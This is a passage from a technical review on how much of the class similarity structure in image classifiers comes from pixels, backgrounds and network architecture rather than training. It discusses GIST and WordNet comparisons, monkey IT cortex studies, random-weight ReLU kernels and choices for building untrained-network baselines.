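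A Fourier transform splits an image into striped patterns of every width and direction. The spatial-frequency spectrum records the strength of each pattern but not its position. The two eight-pixel rows above have identical spectra, although the pixel distance between them is larger than the distance from either to a black row. Buildings and streets contain many vertical and horizontal edges, which concentrate the strength in those directions, while foliage spreads it more evenly. Torralba and Oliva (2003), in *Statistics of Natural Image Categories*, studied such statistics across kinds of images. If the spectra of natural and man-made classes differ in this way, a baseline could separate the two groups without recognizing objects.

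People may not be able to make the same separation. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, describe conflicting evidence on whether viewers can categorise a scene from its spectrum alone. They suspected that the results conflicted because the studies used different levels of category, since a spectrum might separate natural from man-made scenes but not a highway from a street. As their title indicates, they concluded that people need to know where things are in the scene. An algorithm could still use a statistical difference that people cannot.

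Researchers often model early visual cortex with HMAX, which is inspired by the cells that first process an image in the brain. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) describe its stages in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*. The first layer detects edges of different directions and sizes, and the second pools these responses over small neighbourhoods, so that an edge can move slightly without changing the output. Later layers compare the result with stored image fragments, which Kheradpisheh and colleagues' version took at random from the training images. HMAX is therefore closer to an untrained network than a colour histogram is, and its early layers alone are a cleaner simple-feature baseline than the full model.

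### How backgrounds create groups

Aeroplanes usually appear against the sky and ships on water. Images of both contain large areas of blue, so a baseline that compares colours or pixels will tend to place the two classes together. In CIFAR-10 this raises the baseline's score for the split between animals and vehicles, because both classes are vehicles. Birds also appear against the sky, which lowers the score because it tends to place them with the vehicles.

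Brust and Denzler ranked all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, by visual similarity and by closeness in WordNet. The three pairs on which the rankings disagreed most each joined "forest" with an animal. The animals usually appear in front of something like a forest, but WordNet organizes words by meaning and places them far from "forest".

Deselaers and Ferrari measured the effect on a larger scale. They used an early edition of ImageNet with 9,353,897 images in 14,791 categories, and ran GIST both on full photographs and on crops that contained little more than the object. For the distance in WordNet they used a formula by Jiang and Conrath. If $p(S)$ is the share of all images that fall under category $S$, and $A$ is the most specific category that contains both $S$ and $T$, the distance is

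$$D_{JC}(S,T) = 2\log p(A) - \log p(S) - \log p(T)$$

Two categories are far apart when their nearest common ancestor covers a much larger share of the images than they do. For example, carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish.

Visual distance grew with WordNet distance for both full photographs and crops. Below a WordNet distance of about 10, it grew faster for crops. Deselaers and Ferrari attribute this to shared backgrounds. Dogs and horses, for example, often stand on similar ground, which makes the full photographs more alike than the animals are. Above 20, where pairs typically consist of an animal and an artefact, the visual distance between full photographs rose ever more steeply, while the distance between crops levelled off. With most of the background removed, the GIST distances between distant categories were all about the same.

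This suggests that much of the visual gap between animals and artefacts lies in their surroundings, which is relevant to the animal and artefact blocks in trained classifiers. However, only 141,731 images from 548 categories had the outlines needed for cropping, so the two curves come from different sets of pictures. A cleaner test would run the same baseline on full photographs and on crops of those photographs.

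Deselaers and Ferrari also measured how tightly the images of a category cluster. The average squared distance from an image to its category's mean fell from 0.25 for broad categories near the top of WordNet to 0.20 for narrow ones further down. On the crops it fell from 0.27 to 0.18. They then tested how well the image closest to each category's mean represented the rest of the category. The best of these prototypes came from specific natural categories such as "rift valley", which consists mostly of landscapes with sky and grass. The worst came from man-made objects defined by their use, such as "grate", which covers bars fitted to very different things. A simple-feature baseline is therefore likely to recover some natural groups better than functional ones, and one score for the whole tree would hide that difference.

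### Measuring the link between looks and WordNet

The curves of Deselaers and Ferrari rise smoothly, which can make the link between WordNet distance and visual similarity look stronger than it is. Their categories form more than 100 million pairs, and each curve shows averages in 100 bins of WordNet distance. These averages can rise steadily even if WordNet distance predicts poorly how alike two particular categories look. Brust and Denzler avoided this problem by computing rank correlations over individual pairs.

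Brust and Denzler chose five WordNet measures and five visual measures, so that the result would not depend on one definition. The WordNet measures were path length, a variant that accounts for the hierarchy's depth, two measures based on shared ancestors, and Jiang and Conrath's distance. The visual measures were the mean squared error between images, the mean absolute difference, the structural similarity index (a formula designed to match human judgments of image quality), the distance between GIST descriptors, and the confusions of five ResNet-32 networks trained on CIFAR-100. They rescaled every measure from 0 to 1 and averaged the five in each set.

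The five WordNet measures agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, as expected, since they all use the same hierarchy. The correlation among the visual measures was only 0.17. Visual similarity has no single definition, so comparing WordNet with one pixel distance tests only one of many possible definitions.

As a control, Brust and Denzler used an identity matrix, which has a 1 where a class is compared with itself and a 0 everywhere else. It encodes only the information that different classes look different.

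| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Visual average and WordNet average | 0.23 |
| Visual average and identity table | 0.17 |
| Network confusions and WordNet average | 0.39 |
| Network confusions and identity table | 0.21 |
| Four visual measures without the networks, and network confusions | 0.21 |

They concluded that the link between how classes look and where they sit in WordNet is real but weak. The correlation disappeared when they assigned the classes to WordNet positions at random.

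The small difference between 0.23 and 0.17 makes WordNet seem to add almost nothing. But the identity table has so few ones that it could hardly have scored higher. If a fraction $p$ of its entries are ones, its highest possible rank correlation with a list that has no ties is

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

With 100 ones among 10,000 entries, this limit is 0.17. The visual average reached it by ranking each class as most similar to itself. The WordNet average also correlated with the identity table at 0.17. The self-comparisons therefore contribute 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.03, to the correlation of 0.23 between visual similarity and WordNet. Removing them leaves roughly 0.2, so nearly all of the correlation comes from relations between different classes. Leaving the self-comparisons out would have been simpler.

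One of the five ingredients behind the 0.23 comes from trained networks, so it is still not a pixel baseline. The difference between 0.39 and 0.23 doesn't measure the effect of training either, because the confusions appear on both sides. The last row of the table gives a cleaner comparison. The four measures that don't use networks correlate with the confusions at 0.21, though part of this again comes from self-comparisons. A trained network is thus somewhat more likely to confuse classes that are similar by simple measures, but these measures predict only a small part of its errors.

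The networks' confusions match WordNet better than the visual average does. Brust and Denzler attribute this to the networks' capacity for abstraction. Training is a plausible cause, but the networks also differ from a pixel distance in their architecture, which could contribute. The study did not include networks with random weights.

### Category and shape in the visual brain

Neuroscientists faced the same problem before deep networks were common. Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the pathway that processes objects in the monkey brain, and people have a corresponding region. If IT responds similarly to a dog and a horse, it may be representing the category "animal" or just shared visual features, such as four legs and a rounded body.

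Keiji Tanaka's group had found that single cells in monkey inferotemporal cortex respond to moderately complex visual features, not to categories as such. To see whether categories appear in the combined responses of many cells, they recorded 674 cells in two monkeys over several months while showing a fixed set of 1,084 object images. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, reports that images from the same category tended to evoke similar response patterns, while images from distant categories tended to evoke different ones. The table of responses has the same form as a table of network feature vectors, with cells in place of units.

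Other researchers compared such tables with those of simple models, the direct forerunner of the pixel baseline. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014) reviews this work. The strongest division in IT appears to be between animate and inanimate things, with separate clusters for faces and bodies within the animate group. Earlier studies had tested a small number of models, most of them low-level, and one variant of HMAX did not reproduce the category clusters. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) added behavioural evidence in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*. Human IT predicted people's judgments of object similarity better than early visual cortex or a range of computational models did.

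The evidence that the clusters reflect categories is that they match familiar ones and that simple models do not produce them. Both findings are also compatible with the view that visual resemblance is enough to explain the clusters. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) argued for this view from recordings in monkeys, in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations*. Animals tend to have heads, limbs and curved outlines, so a system that groups objects by shape will put most of them together without representing "animal". The failure of HMAX shows only that the features of one model are insufficient, and a better model of shape might succeed.

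People's mistakes also fit the shape account. Kheradpisheh and colleagues showed viewers images of aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships for 25 milliseconds each. Most errors were confusions between ships and aeroplanes. The backgrounds were plain grey or randomly chosen scenes, so a shared blue background cannot explain these errors. The researchers suggest that viewers confused the shapes, since sails resemble wings and both vehicles have long bodies. In ordinary photographs, ships and aeroplanes may therefore group together because of both their shapes and their blue backgrounds, and a colour baseline would detect only the backgrounds.

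Later studies tried to measure both explanations at once. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, asked people to describe 96 images. From the descriptions they built one model from nested category labels such as "human", "mammal" and "animal", and another from visible features such as "eye" and "tail". The two models explained the same component of the variation in human IT, so these data do not support one over the other. Category labels and visible features are hard to separate because animals have eyes and artefacts mostly do not.

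Separating such explanations requires objects for which they make different predictions. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) used animals in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*. A dolphin and a trout look similar, but people credit the dolphin with much more thought and feeling. The researchers picked 12 animals from a set of 40 so that visual typicality and perceived thought and feeling (agency) were nearly uncorrelated, and scanned the brains of 17 people as they looked at the animals. They then ranked the animals by how animate the pattern of brain activity for each one appeared.

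Agency correlated with the brain's ranking at 0.23 with the visual measures removed, and the visual measures correlated with it at 0.12 with agency removed. Together they reached 0.37, close to the noise ceiling of 0.39, the highest score possible with these data. However, one of the two visual measures came from the last layer of a trained image classifier, which may already reflect human categories. That makes it a strict control for agency but a poor substitute for simple image features.

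Recent papers still draw the line between low-level and learned features in different places. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, link category coding in IT to spatial frequency, which a fixed filter can measure. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (2026) compared a model with the brain activity of 26 people who named pictures of 95 objects, and controlled for "low-level visual features" taken from a ResNet, a neural network. Controlling for ResNet features can remove much more than controlling for pixels, so two controls described as "low-level" are not necessarily comparable.

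### Learned features beside GIST

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) made a well-known early visual comparison of learned and hand-designed features. They trained a near copy of AlexNet and plotted four sets of features for the ImageNet validation images. Two sets were hand-designed (GIST and a patch-based method called LLC), and the other two came from the network's first pooling layer and one of its last hidden layers. They reduced each set to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together, and coloured the points by broad WordNet category.

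Clear groups appeared in the late layer but not in the first pooling layer. Donahue and colleagues wrote that the hand-designed features GIST and LLC failed to capture the semantic difference, although they showed "interesting clustering structure". That clustering matters most for a baseline, but the researchers gave no score for any of the four plots, so we can't tell how much of the late layer's structure was already present in the hand-designed features.

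t-SNE is also poorly suited to the question. It preserves near neighbours at the expense of longer distances, so the gap between two clusters on the page says little about how far apart they are in the original features. A tree depends on exactly those gaps. If GIST placed dogs slightly nearer to horses than to lorries, a rank correlation could detect it, but the plot might show one mixed cloud.

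The paper's classification results suggest that a plot can exaggerate the difference. On Caltech-101, a set of images in about 100 object categories, a linear classifier on the network's features reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 training images per class. The best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed features, reached 84.3%. The hand-designed features therefore held a great deal of class information, although the combined method was stronger than GIST or LLC alone, and classification is not the same as grouping classes into a tree.

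Donahue and colleagues also plotted the late layer for a separate dataset of scenes, where indoor and outdoor pictures formed distinct groups. This supports their claim that the features carry over to new images, but it does not show that the groups required learning, because they did not compare the layer with GIST on the scenes or with a random-weight network in either test.

### What a weak pixel score leaves open

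A low score for pixels does not show that the photographs themselves contain little of the hierarchy. Kheradpisheh and colleagues rendered their five kinds of object from three-dimensional models and controlled how much the size, position and rotation varied, in seven steps. Their pixel baseline was a linear classifier trained on grey values. On a plain background, it was almost perfect when the objects did not vary, and fell to about 30% at the largest variation, where guessing would give 20%. On natural backgrounds, it fell to chance. The categories were the same at every step, and people could still recognise most of the objects, so the decline reflects the limits of pixel comparisons.

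The method of reading out the pixels matters as much as the images. On natural backgrounds with no variation in the object, the pixel classifier was more accurate than most of the deep networks. Yet the table of distances between the same pixel values looked random and correlated very weakly with human responses. The distance gives every pixel equal weight, so a varied background swamps the object, whereas the classifier can learn to ignore the background. The classifier's task was also unusually easy, because each category had only about 16 object models on average and, without variation, the same rendered objects must have appeared in both training and test images. Still, the result shows that pixels can separate the classes well and score near zero on a class similarity matrix.

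WordNet's mismatch with appearance can also lower a baseline's score. Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, compared the nearest neighbours of several ImageNet classes in a trained network's outputs with those in WordNet. Red wine was close to wine bottles, beer glasses and goblets in the network's outputs, while its closest classes in WordNet were eggnog, cup, espresso, menu and meat loaf. Scoring against WordNet would penalise a baseline for sensibly grouping red wine with glasses and bottles, so human similarity judgments would be a useful second standard.

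Class groupings that don't appear in pixel distances may still appear in other fixed features. A small shift of an image can disrupt pixel distances while leaving its spectrum unchanged, and colour can separate fruits that edge directions cannot. A study that reports only a pixel baseline has therefore ruled out only the weakest alternative. Even a full set of histograms, spectra and GIST descriptors would leave out the effect of stacking many layers of convolution and pooling, which is present even in an untrained network.

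## Why a network with random weights preserves class similarity

An untrained network computes thousands of weighted sums of an image's pixels, using random weights that don't depend on the images. Images with similar pixels still get similar features, and for simple networks a formula gives their similarity after each layer.

### Random projection

Without the non-linear function, a random layer only multiplies the list of pixels by a matrix of random weights. This is a random projection. Take two images $x$ and $y$ and a single output, whose weight vector $w$ contains independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The output's values for the two images differ by

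$$w\cdot x - w\cdot y = w\cdot(x-y)$$

which depends only on the difference between the images. One output can mislead, because $w$ may happen to give little weight to the pixels in which the images differ. Over many random weight vectors, however, the square of this number averages out to the squared distance $\lVert x-y\rVert^2$.

With $m$ outputs, the average is typically off by a fraction $\sqrt{2/m}$ of the true value, regardless of the number of pixels. This error is 14% for 100 outputs and 3% for 2,048, the width of ResNet-50's penultimate layer. Random projection is also linear, so averaging the projected images of a class gives the same result as projecting the class mean. A class similarity matrix computed after a wide random projection is therefore close to the one computed from pixels.

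### A wide random layer with ReLU

A real layer also applies a non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to similarity. If the layer is very wide, has Gaussian weights with mean zero and has no biases (the constants added to each sum), two inputs with cosine $r$ produce outputs with cosine

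$$f(r) = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2} + r\,(\pi - \arccos r)}{\pi}$$

An output adds to the dot product only if its weighted sum is positive for both images. This happens for half of the outputs when the images are identical, a third when they are at 60 degrees to each other ($r = 0.5$), and a quarter when they are at 90 degrees ($r = 0$). Averaging the products over all possible weight vectors gives the formula. Because no output is negative, the products cannot cancel, and two images with a cosine of 0 have outputs with a cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

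For $r = 0.9$, the square root is 0.436 and the arccosine is 0.451, so the output cosine is $(0.436 + 0.9 \times 2.691)/3.142$, or 0.910. ReLU also halves the squared length of every input on average. Since this affects all images equally, the same formula applies to the next layer, with 0.910 as the new input. The table follows two pairs of images through the layers.

| Random layers | Pair starting at 0.9 | Pair starting at 0.5 | Difference |
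|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.609 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.684 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.937 | 0.810 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.898 | 0.058 |

The more similar pair stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. Both effects follow from the slope of the curve:

$$f'(r) = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

Between $r = -1$ and $r = 1$ the slope is always positive, so a higher input cosine gives a higher output cosine. The slope is also always below 1, so the output cosines of any two pairs are closer together than their input cosines. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) likewise describes a similarity that falls steadily as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees.

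### A sign error about class separation

*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) made a stronger claim that circulated for a time. It argued that a random ReLU layer shrinks the distance between two points more when the angle between them is small. Images of one class usually form smaller angles with each other than with images of other classes. If the claim were right, every random layer would pull images of the same class together and move different classes apart, and an untrained network would sharpen the hierarchy by itself.

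Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, found a sign error in the derivation. With $\rho$ for ReLU and $M$ for the random weights, scaled so that multiplying by $M$ alone would preserve squared distances on average, the correct expected distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \rho(Mx)-\rho(My)\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 - \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\,\big(f(r)-r\big)$$

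where the original had a plus in place of the minus. For images of length one, the layer keeps 45% of the squared distance at a cosine of 0.9 and only 39% at a cosine of 0.5. With the wrong sign, the figures would be 55% and 61%. A random layer thus slightly weakens the separation between dissimilar images. Gulcu and Güngör quote several later papers that repeat the original claim, so readers may still come across it.

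The correction does not affect the result on cosines, which is the same as Cho and Saul's formula. Giryes and colleagues also note a limit of random weights that does not depend on the sign. If an image forms the same angle with a member of its own class as with a member of another class, the layer changes both distances by about the same amount, because its weights do not depend on the labels.

### Which scores survive and which shrink

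Rank correlation, Goodman and Kruskal's coefficient and triplet accuracy use only the order of the similarities. A wide fully connected network (one in which every output depends on every pixel) therefore gets the same three scores over image pairs as the pixel baseline, provided that both use cosines on the same inputs. The tree of single images is also the same, apart from the heights of the merges, if the linkage rule uses the distance between the closest members of two clusters. Reporting such a network as a second baseline therefore in effect repeats the pixel baseline.

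Real networks have finite width, so each layer deviates from the formula by a random error inversely proportional to the square root of the width. This error can reverse the similarity ranking of pairs whose pixel similarities are nearly equal.

A random layer can also change the order of pairs ranked by Euclidean distance if the images differ in length. Suppose the two images in one pair have the same pattern, but the second has 1.95 times the contrast, so their squared distance is 0.90. The images in another pair both have length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 and a squared distance of 1. After one random layer, with the general halving undone, the first pair's squared distance is still 0.90, but the second pair's falls to 0.78.

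Random layers can shrink a score based on the size of the similarities without changing their order. If every within-group pair had a cosine of 0.9 in the pixels and every between-group pair 0.5, the within-minus-between score $\Delta$ would fall from 0.40 to 0.06 after ten random layers. A trained network with $\Delta = 0.40$ at the same depth would then show a training gap of 0.34, although a rank-based score would show none. Dividing $\Delta$ by the standard deviation of the similarities removes most of this artefact.

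Giryes and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a trained network, a 19-layer CNN for ImageNet. They followed 30,000 pairs of images, divided equally into three groups by the angle between the inputs: below 45 degrees, between 45 and 90, and above 90. For the smallest angles, the theory predicted that each layer would shrink the angle by about 5%, leaving 66% of it after eight layers and 44% after sixteen. The measured angles were centred very close to these values, and the three groups mostly kept their order.

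Some of the similarity in a trained network may therefore come directly from the pixels. But the test was too coarse to show whether training had moved related classes together, because with 1,000 classes, few randomly chosen pairs share a class.

### From image pairs to class means

The formula holds for pairs of images, but most class hierarchies are built from class means. This difference did not matter for a random projection, because it is linear. A ReLU layer is nonlinear, so averaging the features of a class's images gives a different result from computing the features of their average image.

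If all images have the same length, the dot product of two class means is the average of $f(r)$ over all pairs with one image from each class. Because $f$ is nonlinear, this average depends on the spread of the cosines as well as their mean. For example, the images in one pair of classes might all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another. In a second pair, half of each class might be photographed indoors and half on grass, with a cosine of 0.9 between images in the same setting and 0 between images in different settings.

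| | Average in pixels | Average after one random layer |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.609 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0 | 0.450 | 0.614 |

The first two classes are more alike in the pixels, but the second two are more alike after one random layer, because $f$ rises more steeply at high cosines and so gives extra weight to a few close matches. The order reverses like this only when the two pairs were nearly tied in the pixels. For cosines between 0 and 1, the slope of $f$ ranges only from 0.5 to 1, so $f$ is close enough to a straight line for large differences to keep their order. The cosine between two class means also depends on the length of each mean, which is shorter for a varied class. So for class means, a random fully connected network approximately repeats the pixel baseline.

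### Comparing patches

In a CNN, each filter covers only a small patch. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to random CNNs with very many filters by applying the same formula to each pair of patches. A layer multiplies the corresponding pixels of two patches, adds up the products, and applies the non-linear function to the result. The next layer uses the resulting table of patch similarities, in which each position summarises a larger part of the image. As the number of filters grows, the table stops depending on which random weights were drawn, so two wide random networks of the same design should produce nearly the same similarities.

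Pooling determines how these patch similarities are combined at the end. If the final features keep their positions, the network compares each patch only with the patch in the same place in the other image. Novak and colleagues prove that in this case it makes no difference whether a filter has the same weights at every position, as in a CNN, or different weights at each one. Global average pooling averages each filter's response over the whole image, so the network compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other.

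The previous section's row of eight pixels, one of them bright, shows the difference. Here the ends of the row are joined into a ring, and the network is a single wide random layer whose filters cover three pixels. The table gives the cosine between the original row and a shifted copy.

| Shift of the bright pixel | Pixels | Fully connected layer | Convolution, positions kept | Convolution, global pooling |
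|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One place | 0 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Two places | 0 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Three or four places | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 1 |

The pixels and the fully connected layer give the same similarity for every shift. With convolution, some similarity remains after a small shift, because some patches at the same position in both rows contain a bright pixel, though at different points within the patch. With global pooling, position has no effect, because the shifted row contains exactly the same patches as the original.

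*Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (Xue and Roshan, 2018) gives a similar example with four pictures, each divided into quarters that hold objects such as a car. Two of the pictures are nearly the same, the third has the same objects in different places, and the fourth shares only one object with the others. Random filters followed by averaging place the first three close together and the fourth farther away. Pixel distances would not group the third picture with the first two because its objects have moved.

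### Texture statistics without training

Global pooling leaves a summary of which kinds of patch an image contains, similar to the patch counts of Deng and colleagues (2010). The summary also resembles a description of texture, since fur, foliage and rippled water are recognisable from small patches wherever they appear.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) showed in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* that architecture alone accounted for a surprising fraction of the performance of some leading methods of the time. Their explanation is that certain combinations of convolution and pooling respond selectively to spatial frequencies and are unaffected by shifts, even when the weights are random.

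A filter with two random weights, 0.8 and −0.5, shows why a network with random weights preserves class similarity. On a uniform row of ones, its response is always 0.3. On a row that alternates between 1 and −1, its response alternates between 1.3 and −1.3. If the network squares the responses and then averages them over the row, the filter gives 0.09 for the uniform row and 1.69 for the alternating row, and shifting the alternating row doesn't change its average. Other random filters respond more strongly to coarser patterns or to patterns in other directions. Together, many such filters measure something close to the spatial-frequency spectrum, which is one of the simple-feature baselines.

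He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) provide more direct evidence on texture in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*. They gave the 19-layer network VGG-19 random weights and described a texture by multiplying the responses of each pair of filters and summing the products over all positions, which discards the layout. They then adjusted an image of white noise until its description matched that of a real texture. The results were almost indistinguishable from the original textures and from those produced with the trained network, although the trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns. Other researchers had earlier produced only noise with a random VGG, which He and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen weighting between the layers.

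They also reconstructed whole images from single layers. They could recover a photograph of a monkey from any of the 16 convolutional and five pooling layers of the random network, while the fifth pooling layer of the trained network rarely preserved even the outlines. For each layer of their main random network, they tried several sets of random weights and kept the set that reconstructed a reference image best. Purely random weights, without this selection, still gave lower reconstruction errors than the trained network.

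A layer can retain an image's content without grouping the image with others of its class. Even if one can recover every pixel from the layer's output, the layer may place a cat nearer to a ship than to a dog, as raw pixels sometimes do.

An untrained CNN with global pooling is therefore a different control from a pixel baseline, and it can find groups that pixel distances miss. If most animals in a dataset have fur or feathers and most artefacts have smooth surfaces, pooled random features could separate the two without any learning. They can also pick up shared backgrounds. Xue and Roshan found that their random network was sensitive to background colour, as expected of a method that averages over the whole image.

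### How well a classifier does on frozen random features

Much of the evidence about random features comes from the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on them. The published results discussed here predate 2021, and most use CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

Xue and Roshan report that Saxe and colleagues reached 53.2% and that a later study by Gilbert and colleagues reached 74.8%, but they suspect that both studies trained more than the final layer. Their own design reached 76.4% with 100,000 random filters, and 53.3% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. It replaces ReLU with the sign of each sum, for which the output cosine also rises with the input cosine. When they trained only the final layer of two standard CNNs with random weights, ResNet18 and DenseNet40, both scored below 53.2%. Accuracy from "random features" thus varies by more than 20 percentage points with the architecture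 and the number of filters.

*CSNNs* (Stuhr and Brauer, 2020) compares random and trained weights in the same architectures. It trains the filters without labels, by grouping similar patches, and then fits a linear classifier with labels.

| Network | Random filters | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 56.4% | 66.2% |
| Three layers | 63.4% | 72.7% |

With random filters, both networks achieved more than four fifths of their trained versions' improvement over guessing. But the trained versions learned their filters without labels, which is a weaker form of training than the labeled training used for most image classifiers. A five-layer CNN that Giryes and colleagues trained with labels reached 82% accuracy on the same dataset.

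The extra layer of random filters seems to help in this table, but the three-layer network also had far more filters. Adding random layers does not always improve accuracy by itself. When Xue and Roshan kept the number of filters at 100,000, going from one block of convolution and pooling to two lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.4% to 70.1% with filters five pixels wide, and from 75.8% to 74.8% with filters three pixels wide. On STL-10, which has larger images, they got their best results with two or three blocks.

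Cho and Saul tested the infinite-width limit by training classifiers directly on similarities from their formula and two related ones. One task was to tell whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall. Error rates ranged from 22.4% to 25.6%, depending on the formula and the number of layers, compared with 22.5% for deep belief nets, a type of trained network in use at the time. On a second task, judging whether a white region was convex, error rates ranged from 17.2% to 20.5%, compared with 18.6% for deep belief nets. The best random features slightly outperformed learned ones on both tasks, but neither task involved recognising objects.

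Novak and colleagues used infinitely wide networks to isolate the effects of architecture. Among eight-layer models on CIFAR-10, fully connected networks were the least accurate, networks with local patches did better, and those with global pooling did best. This order is consistent with the patch comparisons above. They also found that carefully tuned CNNs trained in the usual way could significantly outperform their infinitely wide random counterparts, so architecture did not account for all of the trained networks' accuracy.

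The pixel baseline of Kheradpisheh and colleagues showed that high accuracy does not imply a human-looking hierarchy in the class similarity matrix. The loss of contrast that reduces $\Delta$ to 0.06 after ten layers need not hurt a classifier much, because larger readout weights can compensate.

Two smaller results of Xue and Roshan bear more directly on similarity. They measured how much the distribution of values differed between images of two classes, and divided this by how much it differed between images of the same class. For one pair of classes in STL-10, this ratio rose from 0.52 in the pixels to 0.59 in the random features, and for another pair from 0.56 to 0.76. Convolution and pooling had made the classes more distinct without training, though the comparison for the first pair used only ten images.

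They also searched a collection of 10,000 photographs for those most similar to eight query images, for which people had ranked the best matches. Scored against these rankings, the random network did worse than a trained VGG16 but better than a trained ResNet18. Eight queries are too few to rank the networks with confidence, and the trained networks had been trained only on this small collection. Still, the result is a reason to expect an untrained CNN to score well above chance when the reference hierarchy comes from human similarity judgments.

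## Choices in building an untrained-network baseline

The term "untrained network" covers several controls. An analyst has to choose how to randomise the weights, how to set the network's other stored values, what size of image to use and which layer to compare. In studies that compare networks with brain activity, these choices have changed the size of the gap between trained and untrained networks, and sometimes reversed it.

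### Ways to randomise the weights

The usual control is a fresh initialisation, a network with new weights drawn from the same random distribution as the trained network's starting weights. If the researchers saved those starting weights, using them is better, because the two networks then differ only by training.

Training changes both the sizes of the weights and their arrangement. A fresh network lacks both changes, while shuffling the trained weights keeps their sizes and removes only their arrangement. For example, a filter that covers four pixels in a row and has the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 gives 2 for an edge (pixels 1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for fine stripes (1, 0, 1, 0). Shuffled into the order 1, −1, 1, −1, it gives 0 for the edge and 2 for the stripes. Both give 0 for a uniform patch, because shuffling doesn't change the sum of the weights. A fresh filter with the weights 0.8, 0.3, −0.1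 and 0.6 would give 1.6 for a uniform patch of ones, so it also responds to plain brightness.

The analyst can also add random noise to the trained weights. If the noise has $k$ times the standard deviation of the weights, the noisy weights have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ with the originals, which is 0.71 for $k=1$ and 0.10 for $k=10$. Even a correlation of 0.10 can leave some learned structure. In a filter with 576 weights that average zero, the trained part's response to its best-matching pattern is $\sqrt{576}=24$ times the typical contribution of the noise for $k=1$, and still 2.4 times for $k=10$. The analyst should therefore increase the noise until the hierarchy score stops changing.

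| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | The architecture | Everything that training changed, including the sizes of the weights |
| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | The layer's overall distribution of weights | The learned patterns and the differences between filters |
| Trained weights shuffled within each filter | The distribution, plus each filter's strength and its response to uniform patches | The learned patterns |
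| Trained weights with large noise added | A faint copy of the learned patterns | Most of each pattern and the original distribution |

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, compared shuffled weights with fully random ones, using the monkey brain area V2 as the reference. V2 is the second stage of visual processing in the cortex, and its neurons respond more strongly to natural textures than to noise images with the same spatial frequencies. They took recordings of 103 V2 neurons and searched the second layer of a version of AlexNet for 103 units with the same average preference for each of 15 textures. They then measured the error on images left out of the search.

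The error rose from 0.22 with trained weights to 0.52 with random weights in the first two layers, and stacking three or four random layers did not lower it. Shuffling the trained weights within each filter gave a poor fit, though slightly better than fully random weights did. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the shuffled network benefited from keeping the trained distribution of weights. Scale may also have contributed, because they drew the random weights uniformly from −1 to 1 without matching the size of the trained ones. In either case the benefit was small, so most of the fit depended on how training had arranged the weights. A network with a trained first layer and a random second layer came much closer to the fully trained one, so a partly randomised network is not an untrained baseline.

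### Readout weights before training

An untrained network's readout weights carry no information about the classes, whichever randomisation method is used. The cosine between two classes' weight vectors is a sum of $d$ products, one per feature, which are as often negative as positive. The cosines therefore scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.044 for $d=512$. Among the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes, the most similar pair would reach a cosine of about 0.2 by chance, and agglomerative clustering would merge it first.

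Random readout weights are therefore an uninformative baseline. Their hierarchy score stays near chance whatever the photographs contain, so a researcher who subtracts it from the trained network's score would attribute all the structure to learning, including the part already in the pixels.

Class means avoid this problem because they depend on the images even when the weights are random. The other fair baseline is a readout fitted with labels on frozen random features. The two are closely related at the start of fitting. Suppose the readout begins with all weights and constants at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy, using a training set with $K$ classes of equal size. The network initially gives every class the probability $1/K$, and the step changes the weights of class $k$ to

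$$w_k = \frac{\eta}{K}\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)$$

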